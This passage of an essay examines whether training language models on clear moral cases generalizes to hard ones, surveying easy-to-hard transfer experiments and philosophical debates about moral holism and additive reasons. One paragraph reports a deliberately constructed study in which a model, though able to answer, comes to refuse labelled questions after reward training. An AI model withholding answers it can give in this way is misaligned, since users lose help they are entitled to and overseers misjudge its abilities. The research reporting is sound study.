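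The examples do more than show the model what form an answer should take. Hase and colleagues tested this on MMLU and StrategyQA using trivially simple questions in the same format, and accuracy on the hard test still varied with the difficulty of the examples. They suggest that the examples encourage the model to rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which would be the same for easy and hard questions. They also acknowledge that the model may have memorised the answers to some test questions from its pretraining data.

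Elicitation and the recombination of steps can both occur, and their relative contributions may differ between tasks. Recombination seems to explain Countdown better, because training there taught models when to use particular forms of solution. Elicitation fits the science questions better. According to Premise 1 of the argument from holism, easy training helps *because* hard problems combine simple steps whose meaning stays constant. This is doubtful as a general claim about verifiable tasks.

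The two explanations make different predictions about ethics. If transfer comes from recombining steps, clear moral cases will help only if hard cases contain the same parts and the learner has some practice in putting them together. Holism might then be a serious obstacle, depending on how orderly the variation in reasons is. If transfer comes from elicitation, the structure of moral reasons matters less, and success depends on whether pretraining produced a model that can judge hard cases and whether easy labels can bring that ability out. The ability could be as sensitive to context as holism requires. A model that has read thousands of arguments about coerced promises may be able to judge Anna's second case well, even if nothing in her first case is part of the answer.

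According to Premise 4, only reusable parts would produce transfer from easy moral cases to hard ones. Elicitation might also produce it, so the argument needs a reason to rule elicitation out.

Training on easy problems may not work as well in ethics. A pretrained model can reproduce many kinds of moral judgment, including a careful friend's view, the majority opinion, and the rule of thumb a parent gives a child. All of them condemn Anna in the first case, so training on the label "wrong" does not favor any one of them, and they may disagree about the second case. In mathematics, a developer can add problems that many people get wrong but that have a checkable answer, so that imitating common opinion lowers the score. It is much harder to find moral cases that most people misjudge but whose correct label is beyond dispute.

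Training can select among behaviours a model already has, as an artificial experiment by Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) illustrates. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, they first taught a small model two roles. As "Alice" it correctly answered school science questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and as "Bob" it did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40 percent to zero, because the model now almost always answered as Alice. Throughout, it had the knowledge to answer both sets. The researchers built in the failure deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often such failures happen in ordinary training. It does show that good results on the training cases need not indicate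 which behaviour the training has selected.

### What later experiments found

The 2024 results used models that developers have long since replaced, and later tests have been less encouraging. The main challenge comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, who objected to measuring difficulty by human standards. They took the published results of several thousand language models on six sets of questions, covering science, mathematics and other kinds of reasoning, and estimated difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

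P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a right answer is one half. The method finds the values of θ and β that best fit all the results.

Human measures of difficulty had little to do with difficulty for models. The correlation between the number of reasoning steps and difficulty for models was 0.49 on GSM8k but −0.08 on MATH, the competition problems that Sun and colleagues used. A set of questions that people call hard may therefore include many that are easy for a model, and these may explain part of the apparent transfer to the "hard" set.

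Kordi and colleagues divided each set of questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the others. Transfer was best between neighbouring groups and declined with distance. In some cases the model did worse than it had before this training. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, models trained on the easiest group improved on nearby groups, but the gain disappeared from about the middle of the difficulty range. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

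The conflict with Hase and colleagues is less direct than it looks. Kordi and colleagues compared each model before and after training, whereas the SGR compares easy training with hard training. On ARC, training on any group brought almost no gain, so there was almost no gap for easy data to recover. The developers had also already trained the models to follow instructions, which may have elicited much of the available knowledge. Finally, Kordi and colleagues used only supervised training, which other studies suggest is a poor way to get this kind of transfer.

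*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports training Qwen models on about 800 simpler instances of tasks and testing them on more complex ones. Every method except plain supervised training improved results on the harder instances, and reinforcement learning worked best. However, training brought almost no benefit, and sometimes made results worse, when the same procedure appeared in a different form. This matters for ethics because moral cases usually change in form as they get harder. Easy examples tend to be one or two sentences long, while a hard case may reach the model as a long and partial account from someone involved in it.

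Reinforcement learning on easy problems also has limits. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH. Models trained on hard levels also did well on easy ones, but models trained on easy levels struggled with hard ones. The five models had nearly the same average scores, so an evaluation that reported only the average would have missed this difference.

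Another result from the same paper supports the elicitation explanation. Reinforcement learning on all the MATH training problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's test score from 68.8 to 74.0 percent. Training on a tenth of those problems raised it to 73.6 percent, and training on the test problems themselves raised it to 74.0 percent. If the model had been learning new techniques, one would expect training on more problems, or on the test problems, to help more. Chen and colleagues instead conclude that the training and test problems are too alike for the test to measure generalization.

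*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a study of learned reward models for mathematics, reports a comparable finding. Training with such a reward made a model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time, but did not enable it to solve new ones. Elicitation of this kind is useful, but limited to what the model can already sometimes do. If none of the model's sampled answers about Anna's van is good, rewarding the better ones will not produce a good answer.

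### Hard cases that nobody can grade

All these experiments depend on an answer key. Researchers learned that transfer weakens with distance, or that one method beats another, because they could count right answers on the hard problems. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with tasks that have no answer key.

Some people in the field expect that training on an ever wider range of verifiable tasks will eventually produce good performance on tasks that cannot be verified. Bowkis and colleagues argue that current models' good writing is weak evidence that skill in mathematics or programming has spread to tasks that people cannot judge. People can judge writing fairly well, so developers can train models on human feedback about it.

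Training on an easier substitute works only as well as the substitute fits the real task. Suppose the real task is to design an experiment to test whether a model is honest, and the substitute is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests measure honesty badly, a model can become excellent at predicting their results without learning to design a better test. Labels on clear moral cases might have the same weakness, because a model's success at predicting them does not show what it has learned about the reasons behind the annotators' answers.

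Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this worry in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a small classifier to judge whether a statement is true from a language model's internal activity. They used labelled comparisons of numbers, a very easy task, for training, then applied the classifier to harder tasks. On statements from a fact-checking website, its judgments followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. Nearly all the other methods in the study did the same, whether or not they used labels from the easy task.

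The researchers also mixed solutions to word problems with political claims about what ought to be done, and wanted the political claims to score near the middle. None of the methods that used no correct labels for the task itself achieved this. Their scores for the political claims were about as confident as those for the arithmetic. The test is severe, since number comparisons are much further from politics than Anna's first case is from her second, and the models could not reason before answering. But the result suggests that a developer should not rely on a model's confidence to show where its training on easy problems stops being a useful guide.

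Overconfidence also occurs within mathematics. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the reward model ranked answers to hard problems well, scoring a right answer above a wrong one about 89 percent of the time. But on average it gave answers a 28 percent chance of being right, when only 17 percent were. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* proposes adjusting the scores using about a hundred correctly labeled answers to hard problems. Developers lack such labels for hard moral cases.

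Another response is to divide a hard judgment into smaller ones that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that experts will still disagree about some of the smaller judgments, and that the uncertainties in the answers may be connected. In their example, ten research papers each offer some evidence that a system is safe. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, together they provide much less assurance than ten independent findings would. Moral considerations can overlap in a similar way. Clara cancelled her removal firm and now has no means of moving. These are largely the same harm, so a method that scores them separately and adds the scores will count it twice.

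A developer would have trouble grading hard moral cases even if every moral reason had the same valence in every case. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem on tasks that experts can grade and other people cannot, using the experts' answers as the answer key. It is fairly clear who the experts in physics are, but to apply the method to Anna's van, a developer would first have to decide whose moral judgment counts as expert.

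## What holism about moral reasons claims

In Anna's first case, her promise gives her a reason to lend Ben the van. In her second case, where Ben got the promise by a threat, it may give her no reason at all. Premise 2 generalises from pairs like this one, and its importance depends on how widely the pattern holds. A developer has little to worry about if only a few unusual promises fail to give reasons, but more if every feature that matters in an easy case can stop mattering or count the other way in another case.

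*Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) defines holism as a claim about how the non-normative features of an act give rise to reasons for or against it. A non-normative feature is one that people can describe without evaluating it, such as that the act would cause pain, but not that it would be unjust. On Berker's account, these features determine the reasons for and against each act open to a person, and the reasons determine which acts are right or wrong. Holism holds that if a non-normative feature gives a reason for or against an act in one possible context, then in some other possible context the same feature gives a reason on the opposite side, or no reason.

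Let w(F, C) be the weight of feature F in context C. It is positive if F counts for the act, negative if F counts against it, and zero if F counts neither way. Then, for any feature F that is a reason somewhere:

Atomism: w(F, C) has the same sign in every context C that contains F.

Holism: w(F, C) is zero, or has a different sign, in at least one context that contains F.

A mixed view is possible, on which some features keep their valence and others don't. Berker points out that weights need not be as precise as numbers, but the notation helps to separate three kinds of change. The first is a change of weight. A promise to lend the van probably weighs more if Ben needs it to take his mother to hospital than if he wants to go to the beach. The second is a loss of valence, which happens if Ben's threat leaves the promise with no weight at all. The third is a reversal of valence. Ben's enjoyment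 of driving the van is normally a reason to lend it to him, but if he would enjoy it because he likes frightening cyclists, his enjoyment seems to count against lending it.

Atomists can accept that a reason's weight varies from case to case. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher, listed seven basic kinds of duty in 1930. On Berker's reading, Ross held that breaking a promise always counts against an act, although no general rule fixes how much it counts. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the pleasure and pain they cause, are atomists of a simpler kind. They hold that pleasure always counts for an act and pain against it, in proportion to the amount. So the fact that a promise matters more in one case than in another is not evidence for holism.

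McNaughton and Rawling, in *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, suggest that a reason reverses when its strength falls to zero and then becomes negative. But they also describe a case that a single signed number can't represent, because one fact counts both for and against the same act. For a visitor to Moscow in midwinter, the cold is a reason to wear a coat. If going without one would impress her hosts, the cold is also a reason not to wear it.

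Dancy's own statement of holism from 2000, which Berker quotes, has two parts. The first is that a reason in one situation "may alter or lose its polarity" (its valence) in another. The second is that the reasons in a case need not combine by simple addition. Premise 2 uses only the first, and the section "Whether context-dependent reasons can still be combined by rule" discusses the second.

### Conditions that affect a reason

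Dancy distinguishes a favorer, which is a reason for an act, from an enabler, which allows another fact to be a reason without being a reason itself. Anna's promise to lend the van is a favorer. Dancy's example of an enabler is the fact that nobody coerced the promise. As Lovas explains in *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism*, Dancy thinks a person should keep a promise because she made it. The promise has to be uncoerced, but that isn't a reason to keep it. Nobody has coerced Anna into promising her van to her other neighbours either, and that gives her no reason to lend it to them.

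A disabler stops a fact from being a reason. Ben's threat is a disabler if it cancels the promise. In another of Dancy's cases, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it, but it isn't one if you stole the book from a library. A game of bluff can disable the usual reason against lying, because deceiving the other players is part of the fun.

Intensifiers strengthen a reason and attenuators weaken it. If someone is in trouble, her need is a reason to help her. That reason may be stronger if nobody else is around, and the arrival of a doctor might weaken it. *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013), a seminar handout on Dancy's view, adds "flippers", which are conditions that turn a reason for an act into a reason against it. Dancy's usual example is pleasure in cruelty. In many situations, the fact that an act would please a person is a reason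 for him to do it, but when Little Joe squishes worms for fun, his pleasure is a reason against doing so.

Disabling a reason is different from outweighing it. Suppose Anna freely promised Ben the van but uses it to take an injured stranger to hospital. She does nothing wrong, but the promise still counts, and she probably owes Ben an apology and some help finding another van. If Ben instead got the promise by threatening her, and the threat cancels it, she can keep the van and owe him nothing. An annotator would label both acts "not wrong", so a model that learns only from verdicts gets no direct evidence of whether something outweighed the promise or disabled it.

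### The argument from examples

Dancy's early case for holism rests on examples like these. Written out, the argument has four steps.

a. In one case, a feature is a reason for an act.

b. The same feature is present in another case.

c. In that other case, the feature is no reason for the act, or is a reason against it.

d. Such a pair of cases exists for every feature that can be a reason, or nearly every one.

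The first three steps show that a particular feature can change its valence. Holism as Berker defines it also requires the last step, which no list of examples can establish. Dancy thinks one can produce more examples at will. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he adds that an act's illegality is usually a reason not to do it but can be a reason to do it, as a protest against a law that interferes in private life. In an earlier example, Satan feels pain at every right action. The fact that an act causes pain is normally a reason against it, but Satan's pain is no reason against doing what is right.

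Some critics reject step c. A utilitarian can insist that Little Joe's pleasure does count for squishing the worms, and that the worms' suffering outweighs it. She can explain why this sounds wrong by saying that people who recoil at his pleasure mistake a judgment about the boy's character for a judgment about a reason for the act. The handout also describes this reply, but calls it plausible for only a few of Dancy's cases. It does little to explain the case of the stolen book, because few people feel that I have some reason to return the book to the thief, which the library's claim outweighs.

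When a case can be described in either atomist or holist terms, it can be hard to find anything that decides between the two descriptions. A review of Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* in the *Times Literary Supplement* uses the punishment of a murderer as a test case. An atomist can say that the value of the punishment outweighs the badness of the pain, and a holist can say that the murder reverses the pain's value. The reviewer suspects that each theory may be translatable into the other. If this is true in general, the two theories will agree on every verdict, and a model trained on verdicts would have the same task whichever theory is correct.

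### The argument from other kinds of reason

Since 2000, Dancy has relied more on a comparison between moral reasons and other reasons. The handout sets it out as follows.

- Holism is true of reasons for belief.
- Holism is true of ordinary, non-moral reasons for action.
- Holism is true of aesthetic reasons.
- If holism is true of all these, it is true of moral reasons as well.

So holism is true of moral reasons.

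Dancy illustrates holism about reasons for belief with a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. Normally, when something looks red to me, that is a reason to believe it is red. But if I know that I have taken the drug, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy stresses that the appearance is then no reason at all to believe the thing is red, not even a weak one outweighed by stronger evidence.

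He thinks that nobody has seriously disputed holism about ordinary reasons for action, such as the cold in Moscow. To illustrate holism about aesthetic reasons, he points out that a metaphor can be telling in one place and trite in another. He supports the last premise by saying he finds it incredible that the logic of moral reasons should differ so much from that of other reasons. He also argues that nobody has found a way to tell moral reasons from other reasons, which would be strange if they behaved so differently.

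The drug case is more open to dispute than Dancy suggests. According to the handout, a few epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) would say that the appearance still supports believing that the object is red, but that what I know about the drug gives me a stronger reason against believing it. Many more would deny that facts about how things look are the basic reasons. The case may also be unrepresentative, because it is much harder to describe a situation in which whatever supports my belief that 1 + 2 = 3 would count against it.

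The last premise is weaker still. Dancy's remark that nobody can separate moral reasons from other reasons also raises a problem for his second premise. If nobody can draw the line, "ordinary reasons for action" may already include some moral ones, and someone who doubts that the force of promises varies can doubt the premise on the same grounds. At best, the comparison puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks morality is special. It doesn't show that any particular moral feature changes its valence, so Dancy still needs his examples to show that.

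### Whether a reason includes its circumstances

Most objections to the examples concern step b, the claim that the same feature is present in both cases. An atomist can describe Anna's reason as her having promised freely, and my reason to return the book as my having borrowed one that rightfully belonged to you. Reasons described this fully appear to keep their valence.

Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, describes and rejects two arguments for these longer reasons. The first is that a fact can be a reason only if it is enough to make it true that there is a reason. A promise alone isn't enough, since coerced promises give no reason. The second, from the philosopher Joseph Raz, starts from the claim that something must explain why a promise counts in one case and not in another. According to Raz, holists place this explanation outside the reason, so on their view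 some of what matters to judging an act is not part of the reasons for or against it. But reasons are supposed to be whatever counts for or against an act.

Cullity replies with an argument about explanation. Suppose that the trees next to a vineyard normally flower before the grape harvest, and the flowers keep birds off the grapes. If one year the trees don't flower and the birds eat the grapes, the lack of flowers explains the damage. If the trees never flower that early, it may still be true that flowers would have saved the grapes, but their absence doesn't belong in the explanation. What belongs in a rational explanation depends on what is normal. Cullity holds that a reason must be something a rational person could use to explain her own act to herself. In ordinary circumstances, Anna would explain lending the van by saying that she had promised, and she would have no cause to mention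 that nobody had made threats. So the absence of threats isn't part of her reason, although a threat would have destroyed that reason.

He answers Raz that a condition left out of one reason can still be part of another. For example, the fact that a pleasure is harmless is not part of the reason to pursue it, but the fact that a pleasure is malicious is part of the reason not to pursue it. Holists therefore don't have to leave anything relevant out of the reasons altogether.

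An atomist might accept what Cullity says about how sensible people explain themselves but deny that it settles what their reasons are. People leave many things out of explanations because the listener can take them for granted. Cullity can resist this objection only if he is right to tie reasons closely to motives, which some atomists will not accept.

Dancy also objects to longer reasons. He argues that an atomist who adds the absence of coercion to the reason will also have to add the absence of fraud, the conditions under which coercion matters, and so on. The reason will eventually include nearly everything about the situation, and a principle that mentions it will be useless to anyone deciding what to do. The handout questions whether the list grows like this, since it is difficult to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of his cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of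 Philosophy entry on particularism and generalism raises a related worry that such large bundles of facts would rarely occur twice, so people would seldom act for the same reason on different occasions. McNaughton and Rawling add that reasons this large would make holism false in an uninteresting way, because a feature that includes its whole context can't occur in a different one.

*Reason Holism, Individuation, and Embeddedness* presents a different objection. Dancy needs to separate the feature that is a reason from its enablers to say that the feature stayed the same while an enabler disappeared. The paper's "embedded thesis" is that a feature picked out independently of its context is not a reason. This would undermine Dancy's version of holism, but it wouldn't establish atomism and might count against it too.

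Longer reasons make less difference to training than the dispute suggests. In Anna's first case, she promised freely, the van was hers to lend, and Ben had no evil purpose. The label "wrong" fits the short reason, that she promised, and every longer reason that adds some of the other facts. The case doesn't show which reason is correct, so a model that learns the short one will misjudge the coerced promise. An atomist who believes in longer reasons must expect this failure, as a holist does. The number of conditions matters much more. If each familiar feature has three or four, a developer could include examples in which each condition fails, but no set of examples could cover them all if, as Dancy believes, there is no end to them.

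### Derivative reasons

Another objection is that Dancy's examples work only because he chose superficial features. Roger Crisp argues this in *Ethics without reasons?* (2007), a discussion of *Ethics Without Principles*, where he says the examples are of non-ultimate reasons. In earlier work, which Cullity summarises, Crisp explained the apparent changes in how a feature counts by appealing to virtues and vices. Doing something enjoyable is sometimes prudent and sometimes cruel. Lying is usually dishonest, but a lie in a bluffing game is not. Breaking the law can be unjust, but justice can also demand it. On his view, the ultimate reasons are that an act is cruel or dishonest, and these always count the same way.

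Cullity answers that sensible people don't act on ultimate reasons of this sort. Someone goes to the pub because she would enjoy it, and it doesn't occur to her that going would be prudent. Dancy also denies that the virtues and vices have constant valence. As Lovas reports, he thinks that an act may sometimes be wrong because it is just, and that a person may have no reason to be considerate to someone who is torturing her. These examples are harder to accept than the stolen book. It is at least as natural to say that cruelty to a torturer still counts against an act but self-defence outweighs it, or that resisting him isn't cruel.

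Crisp may therefore be right that dishonesty always counts against an act. But a learner who knew this would still have to recognise which lies are dishonest, and that depends on the circumstances, just as whether a lie counts against an act does.

### Features that never reverse

The last step of the argument from examples extends holism to nearly every feature, and the critics' best counterexamples are to this step. Crisp argues that causing suffering to a non-rational being, such as an animal, always seems to count against an act. He presumably chose a non-rational being to rule out the reply that the victim deserves to suffer. Cullity's example is inflicting suffering on others for one's own enjoyment. Even if someone had to make an evil megalomaniac suffer to save the world, it would be wrong to do it for fun. Cullity found the example by taking a case in which enjoyment doesn't count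 in favor of an act and including the motive in the description of the act. The same method gives other examples, such as stealing for enjoyment or annoying someone for enjoyment.

McNaughton and Rawling describe a "universal reason" as one that always counts in one direction, though it may sometimes count in the other direction too. Their example is the fact that an act would cause someone else undeserved harm. Suppose a villain will harm several innocent people unless you harm one. The fact that your act would cause undeserved harm now counts in favor of it, because harming one person is the only way to prevent more harm, but it still counts against the act. So a holist can't refute the claim that a feature always counts against an act just by finding a case in which it counts in favor. She must also show that it no longer counts against the act in that case.

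This example conflicts with some versions of holism but not with Berker's, which covers only features that people can describe without evaluating them. Calling a harm undeserved is an evaluation. McNaughton and Rawling acknowledge a similar problem with another of their universal reasons, the breach of fidelity, because the idea of fidelity may already imply that one always has a reason not to breach it. Crisp's and Cullity's examples are better evidence against Berker's version, since an observer could establish that an act causes an animal to suffer, or that someone is hurting a person for fun, without deciding what anyone deserves.

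Berker quotes Dancy's concession that he may have to accept a "privileged few" reasons with constant valence, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. In 2004 Dancy argued that if such reasons exist, they are constant because of what they are about, not because they are reasons. He also complained that McNaughton and Rawling had never shown why variable reasons would be impossible without constant ones. They accept that they have no such argument, and think only that universal reasons exist, not that moral thought needs them.

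The views called holism therefore differ widely in strength. Crisp calls a version weak if it allows some reasons to have constant valence and strong if it does not. Cullity makes finer distinctions, and Dancy's later view fits none of them neatly.

| Claim | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Some non-evaluative features change their valence | Cullity |
| Every non-evaluative feature that can be a reason changes its valence | Margaret Little, another leading particularist |
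| Every feature short of a verdict does so, even cruelty | Dancy in 1993 |
| Being a reason never requires constant valence, though a few reasons may have it | Dancy in 2004 |

Berker objects that the claim in the last row is too easy to satisfy. A utilitarian could accept it by saying that reasons in general can vary, but that pleasure and pain, the only features that ever give reasons, happen not to vary.

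### Why holism does not rule out principles

Dancy used to present holism as the main ground for his particularism about moral principles. Other philosophers have accepted one view without the other. As Cullity notes, Crisp and Raz deny that exceptionless principles can settle which acts are right, but they reject holism about reasons. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defend such principles but are willing to accept that reasons vary.

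Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend moral principles, explain how the second combination is possible. A principle can include its own exceptions. For example, under the principle "a promise is a reason to do what one promised, unless someone extracted it by a threat or the act serves an evil purpose", some promises give no reason to act, as holism requires, but the principle has no exceptions beyond those it includes. McKeever and Ridge argue that Kant had a view of this kind. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favor when pursuing that happiness is consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing.

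*A Matter of Principle* (Schroeder 2007) makes the point more generally. For any feature, we can sort the possible cases by whether it is a reason for an act, a reason against it, or no reason. Holism is true if the cases fall into more than one group. A principle exists if each group has a general description, which may be simple. In Dancy's drug case, the fact that something looks red is a reason to believe it is red if I haven't taken the drug, and a reason to believe it is blue if I have. One short sentence covers both cases, even though the valence of the reason reverses.

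Dancy has conceded much of this. Schroeder quotes his admission that he had on occasion been "rash enough" to claim that holism makes moral principles impossible. Dancy now argues that holism would make them "cosmic accidents". If nothing about reasons requires them to behave regularly, a complete set of exceptionless principles could exist only by coincidence, and he thinks moral theory should not rest on a coincidence. McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what morality is. If goodness were non-malicious pleasure, the principle that pleasure is good unless it is malicious would hold because of what goodness is, even though the value of pleasure would vary from case to case.

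Schroeder thinks that Dancy's real target is the assumption, common to Ross and many others, that every reason comes from some feature that is a reason in itself, whatever the circumstances. This target is narrower than principles in general, because one can reject the assumption and still have a completely general theory. Some theologians, for example, have held that every wrong act is wrong because God forbids it. On their theory, no kind of act is wrong in itself, not even disobeying God, yet one rule covers all wrong acts. Hooker (2013), in his *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Dancy's work, reports a similar question from Price, who asks whether there might be principles that state when enablers and disablers obtain, even if these are not part of reasons.

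The distinction between accidental regularities and deep explanations matters less to a learner than to a moral theorist, because a model can rely on any regularity that holds in every case it will meet, even an accidental one. For a developer, Dancy's argument is mainly a reason not to assume in advance that such a regularity exists or can be stated briefly, but it is not evidence that none exists.

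### How much holism premise 2 needs

The argument about training doesn't depend on strong holism. Suppose Crisp is right that causing suffering to an animal always counts against an act. Pessimists about moral training could accept this and still maintain that the reasons in most hard cases don't always count the same way. For example, knowing that it is always wrong to hurt people for fun doesn't help settle whether Anna should hand over the van.

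In another respect, strong holism is too weak for the argument. It requires only that each feature lose or reverse its valence in some possible context, even one as remote as Satan's pain. A strong holist could consistently believe that breaking a promise counts against an act in every case anyone will ever face. If that belief were true, a model that had learned from Anna's first case that broken promises count against an act would never be wrong about the valence of breaking a promise in any of those cases, even though holism was true.

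Premise 2 has to concern the cases a model will actually meet, which means that the features that make easy cases clear, such as promises, lies and harm, must often lose or reverse their valence in hard ones. Cullity's work gives this claim some support. The considerations he thinks can vary include that an act would be enjoyable, that someone needs something, that others are relying on the agent, that the act would be a lie or illegal, that it would force someone against his will, and that the agent promised to do it. Easy labels depend on features like these. He argues that each one fails to be a reason when something bad lies behind it, as with a promise to help with a crime or a murderer's need for information. If he is right, the changes affect ordinary features and follow a pattern that people can describe.

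These arguments do not show how often such changes occur. Philosophers pick examples like the stolen book because the valence changes in them, so the examples are little evidence of how common the change is in difficult cases. In Anna's second case, it is unclear whether the promise has lost its valence. Someone who thinks that Clara's reliance gives the promise some force will conclude that it still counts in favor of handing over the van, and that the difficulty is in deciding how much it counts.

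## Whether context-dependent reasons can still be combined by rule

Suppose the holist is right about Anna's second case, and Ben's threat leaves her promise with no force. According to premise 3, the verdict is then not a combination of parts that a learner could have acquired from easy cases. How plausible this is depends on what counts as a combination. Three claims about verdicts are easy to confuse here:

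- Verdicts are additive: each feature has one fixed weight, and the verdict depends only on the sum of the weights.
- Verdicts are rule-governed: a rule that someone could write down gives the verdict for any set of features, though it may treat a combination differently from the features in it.
- Verdicts are uncodifiable: no rule of finite length gives the right verdict in every case.

Holism implies that moral verdicts aren't additive, because a feature with one fixed weight can't count for an act in one case and against it in another. Verdicts could still follow a more complex rule, since a principle can include its own exceptions.

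If "combination" means adding fixed weights, premise 3 follows from holism. But the effect of a program's instructions also depends on the program's state, and training on easy programming problems still sometimes helps with hard ones. To argue that ethics is different, the pessimist must show that no rule captures moral verdicts, or at least that the rule can't be learned from easy cases.

### The additive fallacy

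Moral philosophers often assume additivity without saying so. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised them for relying on it in what he called contrast arguments. To find out whether a factor matters, a philosopher imagines two cases that differ only in that factor and compares the verdicts. In James Rachels's famous example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the child slips and hits his head, and Jones watches him drown. Because the two men seem equally bad, Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting someone die.

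This conclusion follows only if the factor makes the same difference in every pair of cases. Suppose Ben threatens Anna in two cases. In one she gives in and promises him the van, and in the other she promises nothing. If the promise makes no difference to whether she should hand over the van, it would be a mistake to conclude that promises never matter. It is equally a mistake to infer from Anna's first case that a promise makes the same difference everywhere. Developers who write pairs of training examples that differ in one feature make this mistake if they expect that feature to make the same difference in all other cases.

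Kagan's "governing function" takes the morally relevant factors as input and gives an act's moral status as output. Berker reports that Kagan argued this function is not additive. But a function that isn't additive can still give definite results. If it multiplied two factors, for example, changing one would make no difference whenever the other was zero, yet the result would still be easy to calculate. Kagan's argument therefore counts against adding the factors together, but not against combining them by some other rule.

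Outside ethics, people don't conclude that there are no rules for combining values just because the values can't simply be added. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives everyday examples of what the philosopher G. E. Moore called organic unities, wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. A knife and fork are very useful together, but either alone is of limited use. Tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and an experienced cook may know exactly which ones to keep apart.

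### One interaction term

Suppose each act has a score, which is negative if the act is wrong. Misleading someone scores −2 in ordinary circumstances. Being in a bluffing game scores 0, since it counts neither way by itself. Misleading another player in the game scores +1, because bluffing is part of the fun. An additive model fitted to the single-feature cases predicts −2 + 0 = −2 for the bluff, so it incorrectly classifies bluffing in poker as wrong. Repairing the model requires a term that adds 3 when both features are present.

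Let M be 1 if the act misleads someone and 0 if not, and let G be 1 if it takes place in a bluffing game and 0 if not. The following rule gives the right score in all the cases:

score = −2M + 0G + 3MG

The product MG is an interaction term. It is zero unless both features are present, so it does not change the single-feature cases. It adds 3 to the bluff, bringing the total to +1.

Single-feature examples cannot reveal this +3, however many there are, because MG is zero in all of them. But the bluff is itself an easy case, since almost any annotator would accept it. A developer can therefore teach the interaction using only easy cases, as long as some of them combine features, as even the easiest Countdown puzzles combined operations.

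An additive model could also reach +1 for the bluff if it gave the game a weight of +3. Being in a game would then count by +3 in favor of anything a player did, including taking another player's wallet. With labels that give only verdicts, there may be no suitable weights at all. Suppose that telling the truth is right outside the game and misleading people is wrong, while inside it bluffing is right and announcing everyone's cards is wrong, because it ruins the game. Let m be the weight of misleading, g the weight of being in the game, and c a constant that the model adds in every case. If an act is right when its total is at least zero, the weights must satisfy four conditions:

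c ≥ 0 (telling the truth outside the game)

c + m < 0 (misleading outside the game)

c + g < 0 (telling the truth inside the game)

c + m + g ≥ 0 (misleading inside the game)

The two middle conditions add up to 2c + m + g < 0, and the other two add up to 2c + m + g ≥ 0. These can't both be true. In *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, Keeling gives a proof of this kind for an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go running but together are a weaker reason, because the rain cools the runner. Machine-learning researchers have known about this limit of simple additive models since the 1960s, and adding an interaction term removes it.

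Keeling's main objection to additivity concerns more ordinary cases. He codes each factor as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results without a constant. When only one of two factors is present, the total is w₁ − w₂ or w₂ − w₁, where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Each total is the negative of the other, so they lead to the same verdict only if both are zero. A total of zero must then count either as enough for acting or as not enough. If it is enough, the model can represent cases in which either factor suffices but not cases that require both. If it is not enough, the model can represent only the cases that require both. Keeling argues that no plausible change to the additive model avoids the problem. A separate constant for each kind of act would avoid it mathematically, but it is unclear what the constant would represent, since it isn't a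 reason.

### How many interactions there might be

One interaction is easy to learn, but the number of possible interactions rises quickly with the number of features. With 20 features that are each either present or absent, the rule could contain 190 terms for pairs of features and 1,140 for groups of three.

| Terms allowed in the rule | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| A constant and one weight for each feature | 21 |
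| The above, and one for each pair of features | 211 |
| The above, and one for each group of three | 1,351 |
| One for every combination of any size | 1,048,576 |

Even the last row describes a finite rule, since a table with 1,048,576 entries could list every verdict. Verdicts would be uncodifiable only if the list of relevant features had no end, or if the amounts involved mattered in ways that no formula captures. But a finite rule can still be useless to a learner. If all the terms in the last row were independent, a learner would need an example of each combination, and training on simple cases would teach it very little about complicated ones.

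Anna's second case shows how this can happen with only three features. Suppose people agree on the scores for some simpler cases, where a positive score favors handing over the van. A free promise scores +4, a threat without a promise scores 0, and Clara's reliance on the van without a promise from Anna scores +1. A free promise on which Clara relies scores +6, one more than the sum, because her reliance gives the promise extra weight. A promise made under threat scores 0, which requires an interaction of −4 between the promise and the threat. A threat together with Clara's reliance, but no promise, scores +1.

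The hard case has all three features. A rule that counts features singly and in pairs, but adds nothing for the three together, gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 1 − 4 + 0 = +2. But if a threat cancels a promise completely, the promise has no weight for Clara's reliance to increase, and only the +1 for her reliance remains. Suppose handing over the van is inconvenient enough to subtract 1.5. The pair rule then gives +0.5, so Anna should hand it over, while the cancelling rule gives −0.5, so she should keep it. The two rules agree on every simpler case. The pessimist is therefore right that clear cases can leave a hard one open even when the verdict follows a short rule.

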